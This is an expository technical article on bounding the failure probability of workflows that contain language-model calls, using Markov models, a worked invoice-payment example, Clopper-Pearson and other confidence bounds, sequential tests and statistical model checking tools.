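# Probabilistic guarantees for workflows that contain language-model components

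## Workflows as random processes and the probability to be bounded

A probabilistic guarantee for software is an upper bound on the probability that it fails. Computer scientists worked out the basic theory in the 1980s, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker recount in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, and engineers have since applied it to systems with unreliable parts, such as networks that lose messages and circuits with faulty gates. Such guarantees are now of interest for workflows that contain language models. A workflow here is a program whose steps, called components, include one or more language-model calls alongside ordinary code, tools or people.

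Such workflows can take irreversible actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, lists a misconfigured deployment, an erroneous medication recommendation and an unauthorised financial transaction among the possible results. Koohestani (2025) argues in *AgentGuard* that the critical question for systems built on language models has become how probable a failure is within a given time or budget, whereas testers of conventional software can often hope to show that a fault will never occur.

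### Why runs differ

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a customer-service example with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action: look up the order (probability 0.637), escalate the case (0.202), ask a clarifying question (0.142) or deny the request (0.019). About one run in fifty therefore starts with a denial, which changes the rest of the run. The probabilities depend on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. The probability of a denial is 0.001 at temperature 0.5 and 0.079 at temperature 2.

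Tools also add variation. A database row can change, a web service can time out, and a search can return different pages from yesterday's. Engineers can make the random draws repeatable by fixing the seed of the random-number generator, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that this does not stop webpages or databases from changing.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so there is no random draw, but outputs still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that running one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times on a Qwen3 model at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

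The cause is rounding. Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum, and the order a server uses can depend on how many requests it is processing together. If two tokens nearly tie, a difference in the last digit determines which one is chosen. When the researchers switched to routines that keep the order the same at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines were slower, and in a test on a smaller model they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) observes that evaluation setups and regression suites nevertheless rely on temperature-0 output being reproducible.

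The analysis would still need a probability even if the model were perfectly repeatable. A model that always gives the same answer to the same invoice may still get some invoices wrong, and the chance of failure then comes entirely from which invoice arrives.

### States, runs and the failure probability

To quantify the chance of failure, we can describe the workflow as a system that moves from state to state. A state contains everything that affects what happens next. Hydari and Iqbal include the user's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world, such as files, clocks and databases. In each round, the model produces text, the code parses the text into an action, the environment returns an observation, and the state changes.

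A run is one complete execution, from the input to an end state or to a step limit k. The limit matters because a workflow that loops forever would otherwise never yield a verdict. An unsafe state is a condition of the system that the specification forbids. The failure probability is then

p = Pr(a run reaches an unsafe state within k steps).

This formula depends on two kinds of probability distribution. The input distribution gives the probabilities of the inputs and circumstances in which runs start. Each component also has an output distribution, which gives the probabilities of its possible outputs for a given input. Changing the temperature, the prompt or the mix of customers may therefore change p.

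Many safety rules concern the order of events, which a single state does not obviously capture. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the agent must confirm the user's identity before it opens an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a test of this rule with the guardrail system DynaGuard, in which the agent tried to fetch the order details without first authenticating the user.

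Adding one bit of memory to the state turns this rule into a rule about states. The bit starts at 0 and changes to 1 when authentication succeeds. A state is unsafe if the agent reads order details while the bit is 0. This turns "never do X before Y" into "never reach an unsafe state", so p applies without further change. The full rule in that paper also requires the authenticated user to own the order, so the state must also hold a user ID.

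The same method works for every rule whose violations a finite automaton (a machine with finite memory) can recognise from the initial part of a run. The RWTH Aachen lecture *Verifying Regular Safety Properties* sets out the general construction, in which the automaton runs alongside the system and one checks that the combined system never enters a forbidden state. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, a rule that needs a timer.

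A step limit makes it possible to check rules that require something to happen *eventually*. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses a banking rule under which any transaction above $10,000 must eventually lead to a report. An endless run would never break this rule at any particular moment, because the report could still come. The step limit forces every run to end, and if a run ends with such a transaction made and no report filed, its last state is unsafe.

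### A payment workflow in two versions

Suppose a company uses language models to pay its invoices. One model, the extractor, reads the amount and the payee's account from the invoice. A second model, the checker, compares the extraction with the invoice and passes or rejects it. If the extraction passes, ordinary code sends the payment. If not, the extractor tries again, and after a third rejection a person takes over. A run therefore has at most seven steps: three extractions, three checks, and a payment or a handover. A run enters the unsafe state if it sends a wrong payment. A handover ends the run safely, so p excludes any mistake the person might make afterwards.

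The extractor errs with probability 0.02. The checker passes a wrong extraction with probability 0.10 and rejects a correct one with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented, and they do not determine p on their own, because p also depends on how the attempts relate to each other.

In version A the attempts are independent, so each new extraction is wrong with probability 0.02, whatever happened before. An attempt can end in four ways.

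| Extraction and verdict | Probability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, passed | 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 | Wrong payment |
| Wrong, rejected | 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 | Another attempt, or handover |
| Correct, passed | 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 | Correct payment |
| Correct, rejected | 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 | Another attempt, or handover |

The two kinds of rejection together have probability 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067. A wrong payment can leave at the first attempt, with probability 0.002, at the second after one rejection, with probability 0.067 × 0.002, or at the third after two, with probability 0.067² × 0.002. A run can send only one payment, so the three probabilities add up:

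p = 0.002 × (1 + 0.067 + 0.067²) ≈ 0.00214.

In version B the errors belong to the invoices. Two per cent of invoices are hard, perhaps because of an unusual layout, and the extractor misreads them every time. It never misreads the rest. The checker's verdicts remain independent from one attempt to the next. An ordinary invoice can never produce a wrong payment. A hard one escapes only if the checker rejects it three times in a row, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Hence

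p = 0.02 × (1 − 0.9³) = 0.02 × 0.271 = 0.00542.

That is about two and a half times the value for version A, even though testing each component once on randomly chosen invoices would give the same three error rates in both versions. In version A, each retry has a 2% chance of error, regardless of earlier rejections. In version B, the rejected invoices include most of the hard ones. The probability that an invoice is hard is 0.018 / 0.067, or about 27%, after one rejection and about 87% after two. Retrying therefore mostly gives the checker more chances to accept the same mistake. Version B also leaves more work for people, with about 1.5% of runs ending in a handover, compared with 0.03% in version A.

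Version B is an extreme case of a problem that can happen in practice. An extractor at temperature 0, on a server that reproduces its outputs, would repeat its misreadings in exactly this way. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models the reliability of language-model agents, warns that the usual formulas for repeated trials require the trials to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they do not influence one another and all come from the same process. This assumption can fail at temperature 0 or when trials share the same opening text.

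In version B, attempts *within* a run depend on each other. Whole runs can still be i.i.d. if each run draws a fresh invoice from the same stream and nothing carries over from one run to the next. A tester who counts wrong payments over complete runs therefore does not need to know which version is true.

### Probability and open choice

The value 0.00542 depends on who sends the invoices. The figure of two per cent may well be right for ordinary invoices, but an attacker who knows which layouts the extractor misreads can send only those. We cannot derive the probability of that decision from the workflow.

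The standard representation of such a situation is a Markov decision process. Some states have an open choice between several actions, with no probabilities attached, and what follows each choice is random. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use open choices to represent the inputs to a system, the order in which concurrent components run, and the unknown behaviour of an adversary. A strategy is a rule that settles every open choice, so p has a single value under a given strategy. If no strategy is specified, p has a range, from the lowest value that any strategy can produce to the highest.

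In version B, p ranges from 0, when the sender submits only ordinary invoices, to 0.271, when the sender submits only hard ones. The maximum is fifty times the figure for ordinary post. In version A every invoice carries the same risk, so the sender's choice makes no difference. A workflow's failure probability therefore has to be stated either for a particular input distribution or for whatever input arrives, and the two numbers can differ greatly. Choosing a suitable distribution is a separate problem.

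Koohestani represents a language-model agent as a Markov decision process in which the agent's selection of a tool is an open choice. In the worked example, though, a program-repair agent that has just formed a hypothesis uses code search 75% of the time and searches for similar function calls the other 25%. Given frequencies like these, the selection is better treated as random. A model with fixed weights, prompt and sampling settings has an output distribution, even if nobody can write it down.

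### Computing p when every probability is known

If all the transition probabilities are known, a computer can calculate p by exhaustive probabilistic model checking. In PRISM, a standard tool for this, the user specifies the states and the probabilities of moving between them, then writes the property of interest in a temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time. For the payment workflow, the query `P=? [ F<=7 wrong_payment ]` would return the probability that a wrong payment occurs within seven steps. The PRISM manual recommends a discrete-time Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state, for purely probabilistic systems. It recommends a Markov decision process for systems with open choices.

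The calculation for a Markov chain can run backwards from the step limit. Let x_j(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state from state s within j steps. It equals 1 if s is already unsafe. With no steps left it equals 0 for every other state. Otherwise it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

x_j(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x_{j−1}(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

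In version A, the value at the start of the third attempt is 0.002. At the start of the second it is 0.002 + 0.067 × 0.002 = 0.002134, and at the start of the first it is 0.002 + 0.067 × 0.002134 ≈ 0.00214, as before. For version B, the state must also record whether the invoice is hard. For a hard invoice, the values at the start of the third, second and first attempts are 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271. Multiplying the last value by the 2% share of hard invoices gives 0.00542. If an engineer described version B to PRISM but entered an error rate of 0.02 at every attempt, PRISM would return 0.00214, which is the exact answer for version A.

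Exact calculation is valuable when the model is right. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study of circuits that duplicate unreliable gates to get reliable results. PRISM's results showed that an earlier mathematical analysis had overstated the circuits' reliability in some cases and understated it in others.

PRISM needs probabilities that a language-model call does not supply. The extractor's 0.02 is the total probability of every wrong text it could write, averaged over all invoices. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ texts of 20 tokens. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) say that one could in theory model text generation as a Markov chain with a state for every possible string, but they reject this as impractical. Their tool follows only the most probable tokens, and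 its exact results hold for that truncated process. It also needs the token probabilities, which some users of a model cannot see. Exhaustive checking can therefore handle the retries, limits and handovers around a model call, but the probabilities for the call itself must come from elsewhere, usually from test runs.

### A proof, a bound and an estimate

The strongest claim is that p is zero. Proving this requires no probabilities, only showing that no combination of possible model outputs leads to an unsafe state. In the payment workflow, this method works for the rule "never send a payment before the checker has passed it", provided that the sending code runs only after a pass. It does not work for "never send a wrong payment", because the extractor could misread the input and the checker could mistakenly pass the result.

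When p = 0 is not achievable, one can look for an upper bound on p that holds with a stated confidence, for example "p is at most 0.003, with 95% confidence". Here 0.003 is the bound on the probability that a run fails, and 95% describes the procedure that produced this bound from test runs. If many testers each carried out the whole procedure, at least 95% of them would obtain a bound at or above the true p.

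The probability that a run satisfies the safety rule is easy to confuse with the confidence level of a statistical bound. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* defines a requirement that a run satisfies the rule with probability at least 1 − δ, then describes the rule as holding with "confidence 1 − δ". With δ = 0.05, the requirement allows one run in twenty to break the rule. A 95% confidence level instead allows one test campaign in twenty to report a bound that is too low, and it is compatible with any value of p.

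The weakest claim is a point estimate, the number of failed runs divided by the number of runs, with no margin of error. Version B sends about 5,400 wrong payments per million invoices, yet 200 independent test runs will include no wrong payment about 34% of the time, and the estimate will then be zero. A value of p that PRISM calculates from *estimated* transition probabilities is also a point estimate, however many decimal places it has.

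## Confidence bounds from repeated runs

A tester can bound p without knowing any component's output distribution, by running the whole workflow many times and counting the failures. Give run i the score X_i = 1 if it reached an unsafe state within the step limit, and X_i = 0 if it did not. Whatever happened inside the run, its score is 1 with probability p, because that is the definition of p. If the n runs are i.i.d., the number of failures X = X_1 + … + X_n follows the binomial distribution:

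Pr(X = x) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n−x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x runs out of n. Prompts, retries and vocabulary sizes do not appear in the formula. The two versions of the payment workflow behave quite differently inside, yet each produces a binomial count, with p = 0.00214 for version A and p = 0.00542 for version B. In 1,000 runs, one expects about 2.1 wrong payments from version A and 5.4 from version B.

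This reduction is the basis of statistical model checking, which tests statements about a random system by simulating runs and analyzing the results statistically. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), an overview by Legay, Delahaye and Bensalem, assigns one such 0/1 variable to each simulation. The system has to be a Markov chain only when the property contains nested claims about probability. A finite run must be enough to determine whether the property holds, and the step limit ensures this.

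### Conditions on the test runs

The runs have to be independent, but a memory file, a cache or a half-finished database entry can carry over from one run to the next and break this condition. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the testing tool MultiVeStA deals with the problem by resetting the simulator before each run and supplying a random seed. In an earlier version, the user might have to clear leftover data by hand, but the current version can build a new copy of the model for every run. Groups of similar test inputs also create dependence, which a later section covers together with drift.

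The test runs must also come from the same process as the runs in use, with the same model version, prompts, settings, tools and input distribution. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. The bound is valid only for that prompt.

Runs left over from development can misrepresent how the finished system performs. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues showed this in *PyDSMC* for neural networks that learn to act by trial and error. Researchers often report the scores that such an agent obtains during training, but when Gros and colleagues ran separate evaluations, the training scores mostly fell outside the evaluations' 95% confidence intervals. During training the agent tries out unusual actions and its behaviour keeps changing, so those runs do not represent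 the finished agent. Runs collected while an engineer was still adjusting a prompt likewise do not represent the finished workflow.

The tester has to settle any open choice in the workflow before starting a run. According to the 2010 overview, the method cannot verify models that mix open choices with random ones. In version B, a bound from tests on ordinary post is not guaranteed to hold for a sender who submits only hard invoices.

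Finally, the judge must assign correct scores. If it misses half of the wrong payments, the count reflects p/2 rather than p. A later section covers such errors.

### Dependence between steps

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that standard statistical theory does not directly apply to language-model agents. They propose checking an agent's plan in three successive layers: what the user may ask for, whether the environment permits it, and how the agent carries it out. The guarantee for the whole system then needs a probability for each layer. They object to estimating these probabilities in the usual way because the usual bounds require independent observations, whereas each step of an agent's trace depends on the earlier context. They add that identical instructions may yield different plans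 on different occasions, which they call non-stationarity.

Steps within a run depend on earlier steps, as the repeated misreadings in version B show. But the binomial count uses one score per run, and runs that start afresh can still be independent. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which evaluates game-playing agents, similarly treats complete card-game hands between a fixed agent and fixed opponents as i.i.d., although moves within a hand depend on earlier moves.

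A process is non-stationary when its probabilities change, for example because a provider updates the model. The point about different plans does not establish this either, since a die gives different numbers on successive throws while its probabilities stay the same. The objection holds for estimates that treat the steps inside a trace as the sample. It cannot be an objection to using one variable per simulation as such, because Bensalem co-wrote the 2010 overview, which starts from that method.

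Complete runs can supply most of the numbers that the three-layer design needs. Each run gives a 0/1 score for whether the first layer's guarantee held. To estimate how often the second layer's guarantee holds when the first one does, the tester uses only the runs in which the first held.

The objection has more force for an agent that never restarts, or one that carries memory from task to task. A year of continuous operation may then amount to a single observation, however many steps it contains. In *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, Zhang and Kang warn that their simplest bound is less reliable for correlated interactions, such as conversations and loops of tool calls. They count each input-output pair as one observation. Their warning applies when a tester scores every turn of a conversation, and giving the whole conversation a single score avoids the problem. For traces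 that can't be split into separate observations, Bensalem and colleagues suggest, as a partial remedy, bounds based on martingales, which are random processes that allow each step to depend on the past.

### Two bounds for a fixed number of runs

The simplest bound rests on an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959 and that also bears the name of Hoeffding, who generalised it. Let p̂ = X/n be the observed failure rate. The probability that p̂ misses p by ε or more, in either direction, is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for n gives the number of runs required:

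n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs after rounding up. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs.

The formula does not contain p, so it has to cover the worst case, a failure probability near one half, where counts vary most. This makes the bound much looser than necessary when failures are rare. For an upper bound alone, the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which gives a bound of 0.039 after 1,000 runs without a failure. Thirty-nine wrong payments per thousand would be intolerable, but the same runs support a much tighter bound.

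The loss matters less when failures are common. Zhang and Kang tested a coding agent on 1,200 programming problems and scored a result as unsafe if the program failed to compile, raised an exception or called a forbidden function. They report an unsafe rate of 14.2% and a Hoeffding bound of 17.1%. (Their own formula gives 18.1% for 1,200 samples.)

A sharper bound, due to Clopper and Pearson, uses the binomial formula itself. After x failures in n runs, the upper bound u is the solution of

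Σ C(n, i) · u^i · (1 − u)^(n−i) = δ, where the sum runs over i = 0, 1, …, x.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing x failures or fewer if the failure probability were u. At any value above u, so good a result would be less probable than δ, and the bound excludes all such values. (If every run fails, the bound is 1.)

The bound is below the true p only if the count is so low that, under p, a count that low or lower has probability less than δ. All such counts are at or below the highest of them, so the probability that the bound is below p is less than δ.

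With no failures, only one term of the sum remains, and the equation becomes (1 − u)^n = δ. Hence

u = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For 1,000 clean runs and δ = 0.05, u ≈ 0.00299. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n for any large n, which statisticians call the rule of three. No valid method can give a smaller upper bound for a clean record without further information, as the next section explains.

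One failure in 1,000 runs raises the bound to 0.0047. With two failures, the equation has three terms and its solution is u = 0.0063. At that value, the probabilities of zero, one and two failures are about 0.002, 0.012 and 0.037, which add up to 0.05 before rounding.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns et al., 2025) recommends the Clopper–Pearson method over Okamoto's. For a two-sided margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701 runs, the number required when half of them fail, while Okamoto's method needs 18,445. The difference is much larger when the failure probability p is near zero. Showing that p is at most 0.003 takes 998 failure-free runs with Clopper–Pearson and over 166,000 with the one-sided Okamoto bound.

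All of these bounds concern a single run. The bound u after 1,000 clean runs is defined as the value of p at which 1,000 runs would all succeed with probability 5%. A perfect record over 1,000 test runs is therefore compatible with a 95% chance of at least one wrong payment in the next 1,000 invoices.

Repeated attempts at one task need more care, because the agent may keep its progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task. Evaluators often divide such a task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and record whether it passes. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten trials at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, evaluators can conclude with 97.5% confidence that it has at most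 a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the same results support that bound for only 10 attempts.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also require the success rates measured in the test to be upper bounds on the agent's chance of success after *every* possible history in deployment, not just on average. They give the example of a hidden factor, present with probability r, that determines the outcome of every attempt in a campaign. Each of two milestones then has success probability r when tested from a fresh start, and an agent that keeps its progress completes both in two attempts with probability r, where independent attempts would give r². Hard invoices play the same role in version B. A tester who scores entire campaigns, including all their attempts, does not need this assumption, but each observation then takes much more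 testing.

### Where the normal approximation fails

Many textbooks use a different upper bound, based on the normal distribution. For 95% confidence, it is p̂ + 1.645 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). If no run failed, p̂ is 0 and so is the bound, which would mean that failure is impossible.

The formula's bound falls below the true p too often for the stated confidence, which allows this in at most 5% of campaigns. In version A, 11.7% of campaigns of 1,000 runs include no wrong payment, so at least that share of testers would report a bound that is too low. In version B, the bound is too low whenever there are two failures or fewer, which has probability 9.3%. The formula estimates the spread of the count from the count itself, so a tester who happens to see few failures also underestimates the uncertainty.

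The Wilson interval, a refinement of this approach, does not collapse to zero. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing language-model agents by repeated runs, uses it as the primary method and uses Clopper–Pearson for the formal proof. After 1,000 clean runs, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.0027. If the true p were just above that value, 1,000 clean runs would occur with probability 6.7%, and whenever they did, the bound would be too low.

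Budde and colleagues classify both methods as unsound. Such methods may reach the stated confidence on average over all values of p between 0 and 1, but a guarantee for a particular workflow has to hold at that workflow's p. Any workflow one would consider deploying has a p close to zero, which is one of the regions where these approximations perform poorly.

### What 95% confidence means

Suppose many testers each run version B 1,000 times and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound. Those who see no failures report 0.0030 and those who see one report 0.0047, both below the true p of 0.00542. Those who see two or more report at least 0.0063, which is a valid bound. The probability of zero or one failure is 2.8%, so just over 97% of testers obtain a valid bound. For version A, every tester obtains a valid bound, because even zero failures gives a bound above the true p of 0.00214. The confidence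 level is the minimum share of valid bounds, and the actual share can be higher because failures come in whole numbers.

A tester who has obtained 0.0030 for version B cannot tell from the record whether this is one of the unlucky campaigns. The 95% describes the procedure, and because p is a fixed number, it is wrong to say that p is below 0.0030 with probability 95%. The 95% also holds only if every campaign is reported. If ten teams test the same workflow and the company publishes the lowest bound, that bound no longer has 95% confidence.

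Bayesian statistics allows a probability statement about p itself. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each value of p was before the test, and updates it with the results. The prior is usually a Beta distribution, which belongs to a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With a uniform prior, 1,000 clean runs give a 95% probability that p is below 0.00299, which matches the Clopper–Pearson bound to three significant figures.

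The agreement depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and lowers the 95% limit to 0.0019. Under the uniform prior, the probability before testing that p is below 0.003 is only 0.3%, which may be far too pessimistic for a carefully built workflow. A company with records from many similar workflows might be able to defend a more favourable prior, but a regulator who rejects the prior has no reason to accept the result. Bhardwaj offers both a Bayesian and a frequentist calculation for checking whether an agent has become worse since the last version. He considers it an advantage of the Bayesian one that it answers this question directly.

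### Stopping when the result looks good

The bounds so far assume that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. But test runs cost money, and testers naturally want to look at the results as they come in.

Suppose the company wants a bound of 0.005 or less. The tester recalculates the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound after every run and stops as soon as it is low enough. This takes 598 runs if there are no failures and 947 if there is one. In version B, p is 0.00542, so a bound of 0.005 or less is always an error. If the number of runs is fixed beforehand, the probability of this error is below 5%. Checking after every run gives the error more chances to occur, and its probability reaches nearly 9% within 2,000 runs. Without a limit on the number of runs, the recalculated bound eventually falls below the true p with probability 1.

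An inconclusive result also tempts testers to keep adding runs until the agent passes. Bhardwaj's framework returns "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive", depending on where the confidence interval lies relative to a required pass rate. In one of his examples, the requirement is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its tests. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 and 100 runs, and a pass after 200. The tester can use that pass if they planned 200 runs from the start, but not if they planned 50 and extended the test twice, because the agent then had three chances to pass.

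Some tools use a stopping rule that makes their stated confidence unreliable. The Chow–Robbins method, in the form that Budde and colleagues describe, recalculates the normal interval after each run and stops once it is narrow enough. The stated confidence holds only in the limit as the required width approaches zero. Using Clopper–Pearson intervals instead does not fix this, because the interval's width, and therefore the stopping time, still depends on the observed failure rate. Budde and colleagues tested the Chow–Robbins method on 44 problems concerning average costs and rewards. In 16 of them, the intervals had significantly less than their nominal 95% coverage, and in the worst case they contained the true value only 72% of the time.

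### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, allows a decision after every run. The tester chooses an acceptable failure probability, say 0.001, and an unacceptable one, say 0.01. After each run, the tester compares how probable the results so far would be under each value.

Adding the logarithms of the likelihood ratios is easier than multiplying the ratios. A clean run is slightly more probable at a failure rate of 0.001 than at 0.01, so it changes the total by ln(0.99/0.999) = −0.00905. A failure is ten times as probable at 0.01, so it adds ln 10 = 2.303. If each kind of error may occur at most 5% of the time, the limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05) = ±2.944. The workflow passes when the total reaches −2.944 and fails when it reaches +2.944.

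With no failures, the workflow passes after 2.944/0.00905 runs, which rounds up to 326. Each failure adds 2.303/0.00905, or about 254, to the number of clean runs required. The test rejects the workflow if two failures occur within the first 185 runs, which happens in 55% of campaigns if p is 0.01. A fixed-size test with the same error limits would need 628 runs and allow at most two failures.

The repeated looks do no harm here, for a reason that fits in a few lines. Every record that ends in a pass is at least 19 times as probable under 0.001 as under 0.01. The probabilities of all such records under 0.001 add up to at most 1. Under 0.01 they therefore add up to at most 1/19, or 5.3%, no matter when the test stops. (Wald's limits are approximate, which is why this is slightly more than 5%.)

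The test controls errors only when p is at or outside the two chosen values. Statisticians call the range between them the indifference region, where either verdict is permitted. Both versions of the payment workflow fall in this region. Version B, with p = 0.00542, passes about a third of the time. A pass is therefore evidence that p is below 0.01, but it would not justify a company's claim that p ≤ 0.001.

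Bhardwaj applies Wald's sequential test to language-model agents and reports that the test needed 78% fewer runs than a fixed-size test in each of three scenarios. His planning figures need checking before use, because in one example he puts the fixed-size test at 109 runs, but the formula he cites gives 190.

### Confidence sequences

Wald's test decides between two values that the tester must choose in advance. A confidence sequence, as *AV-AIVAT* defines it, gives an interval after each observation, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all of these intervals simultaneously contain the true value. The tester may therefore stop for any reason, or continue after a result that already looked sufficient.

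One construction divides the permitted error probability δ among the looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, assigns δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²) to the look after observation n. These amounts add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. The interval computed at that look has the Hoeffding margin √(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n)). The probability that at least one interval is wrong is no more than the sum of the individual error probabilities, so it is at most δ.

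This construction is loose for rare failures because it relies on the Hoeffding bound. A tester who can check the results less often can apply the same idea to Clopper–Pearson, for instance by planning checks after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 runs, with error allowances of δ/2, δ/4 and δ/8, and so on.

The tester can also check the results after every run by extending Wald's ratio, though the resulting bound is moderately looser. The tester replaces the probability of the observed record under one alternative value of p with the average of its probability over all values of p between 0 and 1. The tester then excludes any value of p under which the record is less than δ times as probable as this average. After n clean runs the average is 1/(n + 1), and the upper bound is 1 − (δ/(n + 1))^(1/n).

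| Permitted looks | Method | Bound after 1,000 clean runs | Bound after 4,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at a number fixed in advance | Clopper–Pearson | 0.0030 | 0.00075 |
| After 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, … runs | Clopper–Pearson with divided error | 0.0037 | 0.0013 |
| After every run | Averaged likelihood ratio | 0.0099 | 0.0028 |
| After every run | Hoeffding with divided error | 0.095 | 0.051 |

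All the bounds in the table have 95% confidence. A few planned looks raise the bound only slightly and are probably the best compromise for most test campaigns. Unlimited looks roughly triple the bound after 1,000 runs, even with the better of the two methods.

### Statistical model checking and its tools

Younes and Simmons in 2002, and Hérault and colleagues in 2004, introduced statistical model checking as an alternative to exhaustive calculation. Exhaustive tools such as PRISM have to work through a system's states, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of components, while a simulation only has to track the current run. Younes and Simmons used sequential tests like Wald's to decide whether a probability exceeds a threshold. Hérault and colleagues estimated the probability itself, using an inequality like Okamoto's to calculate the number of runs in advance. Engineers have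 since applied the method in fields including hardware, biology and computer security.

Budde and colleagues examined the default methods of eleven of the tools and found several statistically unsound. Of the eight tools that can estimate a probability from a given number of runs, five used a sound method, though three of those relied on the inefficient Okamoto bound. Of the ten that can run until the interval reaches a chosen width, only two used a sound method. The simulation mode of PRISM, which can also sample runs, used an approximation related to the normal interval in both cases. Budde and colleagues changed their own tool, modes, to use Clopper–Pearson by default. When a user specifies a width, the new version calculates a sufficient number of runs beforehand, which avoids the stopping problem.

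Applications to language-model agents are still rare. In their review, Dantas and colleagues found only one study, *ProbGuard*, that treats safety as a matter of probability.

Blando and colleagues provide an early example of applying a standard statistical model checker, MultiVeStA, to a system that contains a language model. They used Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents of two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. In their version, one agent receives short sentences from its neighbours, such as "Sky is beautiful", and uses a language model at temperature 0 to decide which neighbours are similar. The other agents follow the original rule. MultiVeStA estimated the average share of satisfied agents at each step up to step 60, with 95% confidence and an interval width of at most 0.1.

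Twenty simulations were enough for both versions, and the results were statistically indistinguishable. The original model took about 2 seconds in total and the modified one took 8,917 seconds, or almost two and a half hours. Each simulation of the modified model required 61 calls to the language model, at about 7.3 seconds per call.

So few runs were enough because the share of satisfied agents varied little between simulations. (Budde and colleagues list MultiVeStA among the tools that use the Chow–Robbins rule, so the 95% is approximate.) Twenty runs are too few to bound the probability of a rare failure tightly. If a tester had checked the same 20 runs for an unsafe state and found none, the Clopper–Pearson bound on p would be 0.139. Version B of the payment workflow would complete 20 runs without a failure 90% of the time.

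In the study's preliminary checks, which were smaller still, Blando and colleagues tried four sizes of model on four messages, with three repetitions for each message and role. The two smallest models sometimes chose the wrong answer or got stuck without finishing, and the two larger ones made no mistakes. Three correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence, even if repetitions at temperature 0 count as independent. Runs that get stuck also need a score. A tester who drops them estimates the failure probability of only the runs that finish, which may be lower than p.

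At the speed Blando and colleagues measured, running 1,000 simulations one after another on the same machine would take more than five days. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure probability would be 0.003.

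## What an unknown output distribution rules out

It is tempting to argue that no bound on p is possible for a workflow that contains a language model. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities with which the model produces its possible outputs.
2. There are too many possible outputs to list them and check each one.
3. The failure probability is the total probability of all unsafe runs, so it depends on those outputs.
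4. Nobody can bound a total without knowing its terms.

If all four were true, the only defensible upper bound on p would be 1. Bensalem and colleagues make a weaker version of this argument. They write that engineers cannot list all of an agent's possible failures at design time, and conclude that testing alone cannot give the assurance that safety-critical uses need. They do not conclude that guarantees are impossible, and their own architecture uses probabilistic ones.

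With black-box access, where a tester sees outputs but not their probabilities, the model's output distribution is indeed unknown. The list of outputs is also far too long. And p really is a total:

p = Σ q(r) · u(r), where the sum runs over all possible records r of a run.

The probability of an unsafe run is the sum of q(r)u(r) over all possible records r, where q(r) is the probability of the record and u(r) is 1 if the run was unsafe and 0 otherwise. This sum is the mean of u, so a tester can estimate it by sampling, without knowing q(r). Each run draws a record with probability q(r), and a judge (a person or program) decides whether the run was unsafe, which gives u(r). After 1,000 runs with no unsafe result, the 95% upper bound on the probability of an unsafe run is 0.003, whether the workflow has ten possible records or 10¹⁰⁰.

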